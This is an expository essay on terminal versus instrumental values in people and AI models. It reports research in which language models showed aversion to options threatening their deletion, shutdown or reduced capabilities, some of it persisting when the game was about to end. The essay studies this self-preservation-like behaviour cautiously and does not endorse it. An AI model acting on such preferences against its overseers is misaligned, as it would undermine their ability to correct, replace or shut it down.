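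A newer study, *How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (2026), tried to separate the model's contribution from the effect of how it was asked. It concluded that only three outcomes were measured well enough for another method to give the same result: human oversight, accepting criticism, and what the model's successor would be like. For four others, including deletion of the model's weights (the numbers that define it), continuity of its memory, and leaving a distressing conversation, the study could not isolate any variation specific to particular models. Anthropic's Claude gave the same answer every time under one method, so the main analysis excluded it.

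Two of the models in that study, Hermes and Llama, started from the same weights and differ only in post-training. Their preferences agreed less with each other than with those of unrelated models, which suggests that post-training largely determines the preferences these methods detect. Researchers therefore have a reason to measure each version of a model separately. Preferences that come from post-training needn't be superficial, since a person can also acquire a terminal value through training, as Kate did at medical school.

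### Cutting the link for a language model

Even a perfectly stable ranking of a model's preferences would not show which of them are terminal. Marklund and colleagues described the same problem with Alice, whose choice of vegetables fits two different explanations. Few studies of language models have tried to distinguish terminal from instrumental preferences.

Mazeika and colleagues tested whether AI models value situations according to the outcomes they are likely to lead to. They wrote twenty small scenarios, each with two starting situations and two possible endings. If the better ending follows 70% of the time from the first situation and 20% from the second, and the model values the better ending at 10 and the worse one at 0, it should value the starting situations at 7 and 2. Larger models' ratings fitted this pattern more closely. The fit was much worse when the researchers used unrealistic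 probabilities, for example that working hard makes promotion less likely.

So the larger models rated means roughly as they should, given the ends and how the world usually works. But this doesn't show that a model would stop favouring hard work if it learned that hard work no longer led to promotion. The researchers also decided which situations counted as endings. A promotion may itself be a means to money or respect, and the pattern is equally consistent with that.

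*Beyond Mimicry* (2025) came closer to a broken-link test. It had models play a game in which one option carried a threat such as deletion, shutdown or reduced capabilities. In some trials, the researchers told the model it was in the final round. A model that avoided the option only because of how the threat would affect later rounds should have avoided it less in the final round.

The results were mixed. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro kept avoiding the threats and became slightly more averse to deletion. Claude models avoided the option more in the final round, the opposite of what the instrumental explanation predicts. OpenAI's GPT-5 provided some support for that explanation, because its aversion to reduced capabilities was no longer statistically significant in the final round. But the measured effect fell only from −0.20 to −0.16, so the test may have been too weak to detect the remaining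 aversion. GPT-5's aversion to deletion and shutdown remained significant.

These results don't show that any of the models wants to survive for its own sake. A model that is deleted after the last round can't do anything else it might value, so ending the game removes only one instrumental reason to avoid deletion. As with John's visit to Mary, a tester has to remove all such reasons. The tester could tell the model that an identical copy will carry on all its work, then see whether it still objects to deletion. The models may also be repeating what people have written about death and about machines that fear it. *How much of a measured AI preference is the model* couldn't measure attitudes to deletion reliably, so the results of a single game need repeating with other methods.

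### Early values and later ones

Some people doubt that the distinction between terminal and instrumental values fits real agents, however well one measures their preferences. The AI researcher Richard Ngo compares it to sorting genes into "instrumental" ones, which help an organism to reproduce, and "terminal" ones, which the organism exists to pass on. The genes that plants use to make chlorophyll would look terminal, because they hardly ever change and other genes have evolved in ways that help to pass them on. But they persist because they came early, later genes adapted to them, and replacing them now would disrupt too much else, not because evolution specially favors chlorophyll.

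Ngo thinks human values develop in a similar way. A child starts with a few wants and finds strategies for satisfying them. Some of these strategies become fixed, and the child then finds further strategies to serve them. On this view, one can describe a person's goals by how easily each could be replaced and which tend to override others, without supposing that a few are terminal.

This would explain why the results of the broken-link test are so often a matter of degree. It also fits Allport's example of a sailor who still loved the sea after he no longer needed the wages. But many means never become ends. For example, people can do a job for decades without coming to like it. People also sometimes love something the first time they try it, even though it served no earlier goal. So the theory needs to explain why some strategies turn into ends and others don't.

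Another objection rests on a comparison between a person's goals and a growing company. The founders hire staff, who hire more staff, and eventually the staff may push the founders out, as subgoals may displace the goals they were meant to serve. Perhaps this usually happens, but if the founders could prevent it without giving anything up, they would have every reason to. Ngo answers that you can't hire people without giving them some influence over the company's culture, and he thinks that new goals likewise always become terminal to some extent. This may be true of people, but it is less clear why a very capable planner couldn't pursue a subgoal without becoming attached to it.

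### Values in the way an agent divides up the world

In *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities*, Aronowitz (2024) questions whether one can separate what an agent cares about from how it sees its options. Her main example is Masha, who grew up keeping Jewish religious law and is now an atheist. Masha no longer thinks mixing meat and dairy matters. But when she plans lunch, she still asks herself "meat or dairy?", which can lead to a different lunch than "spicy or not?" would. Aronowitz thinks Masha is ambivalent and still partly holds her old values.

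One could object that the way an agent divides up its options merely reflects its goals. Suppose a designer builds a robot to get out of hedge mazes. The best way to represent a maze is the one that best balances the quality of the robot's plans against the computation required. A floor plan is probably enough, whereas a robot that trims the hedges needs a map that also includes their height. In both cases, the designer can work out the representation from the goal, so the representation adds nothing to what the robot values.

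Aronowitz argues that people are different because their ways of dividing up the world also come from language, culture and personal history. In one experiment she cites, French and German speakers pressed a key whenever they thought a new event had begun in a film. The French speakers were more likely to press it when someone changed direction, because their language tends to use a new verb there. Reorganising one's memories every time one's values changed would also take a lot of effort, so it makes sense for old divisions to persist.

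Aronowitz thinks this changes what an agent should do when its habits don't match its declared values. Hamza says he cares about birds and always picks the option he thinks will harm them least. When he buys windows, he compares single with double glazing, although he knows the coating affects birds more. On the usual view, he has simply made a mistake and should start comparing coatings. On her view, if he regularly overlooks what affects birds, he is ambivalent about them, and could become consistent by either paying more attention or caring less.

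The usual view seems better for at least some people like Hamza. If a friend mentions the coating and he immediately changes his order, he probably cared about birds all along and had forgotten to apply what he knew. If he shrugs, "ambivalent" is a fair description. The French and German experiment shows that a person's divisions can come from their culture, but not that such divisions contain values. Aronowitz says she knows of no experiment on whether people's past values survive in this way. She also says her argument doesn't apply to ideal agents, who could reorganise an option without effort.

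### Evolved agents without a single utility function

Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, argues that evolution gave organisms many separate ways of judging what is good for them. A bitter taste makes an animal spit out a berry that might have poisoned it. Pain, thirst, fear and curiosity also guide it away from danger or towards what it needs. He calls these mechanisms *vicarious selectors*, a term from the psychologist Donald Campbell, because they reject bad actions before natural selection can eliminate the animal. They respond to different things, often conflict, and are never combined into a single score. For example, a man who is very hungry eats without restraint, but when he is less hungry, he remembers that he wants to lose weight.

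Heylighen thinks disagreements between selectors are useful because one selector can restrain another. Like Pollock, he argues from the number of possibilities, but he concludes that no real agent could make all its decisions by maximising a single function. A chess player with about 30 possible moves on each of 60 turns would have to examine roughly 4 × 10⁸⁸ sequences to find the best one. He therefore thinks an agent needs a variety of values to decide what deserves attention.

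The point about computation is weaker than it looks, because an agent can have one terminal value and still need many rough guides to pursue it. Chess programs, for example, beat every human player without examining all those sequences, by using shortcuts that serve a single aim. Heylighen's biological argument is more convincing as a description of people and animals, but it counts against a single utility function, not against terminal values. Someone can want food when hungry, company when lonely and rest when tired, each for its own sake, without a formula for weighing them against one another.

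He also distinguishes organisms, which have inherent values because they must keep themselves alive, from language models, which have only preferences acquired from human writing and feedback. This difference in origin doesn't settle whether a model would keep a preference that no longer led to its former consequences. A person's love of music is also acquired, and it can persist after such a change.

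### Planning with an idealised distinction

An agent can still use the distinction between terminal and instrumental values even if its values change, conflict or lack clear boundaries. For a particular decision, it can treat some wants as ends and ask which other wants depend on them. Suppose a man is about to drive to the supermarket for chocolate when he hears that it has none. He can see that he should stay home without having a complete theory of his motives. If he treated both the drive and the chocolate as ends, the news would give him no reason to change his plan.

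Distinguishing terminal from instrumental values also helps an agent find its mistakes. A doctor can correct Alice about vegetables if she eats them only for her health, but not if she eats them because she likes the taste. Two equally strong wants may therefore need different treatment, even if she has had neither since childhood.

The distinction is least clear when two wants support each other. Suppose a man wants to marry his partner and to make his partner happy, then learns that his partner would hate being married. If he wanted to marry only for his partner's sake, he can give up the idea. If he finds that he still wants to marry, he has two conflicting ends and has to decide which matters more to him.
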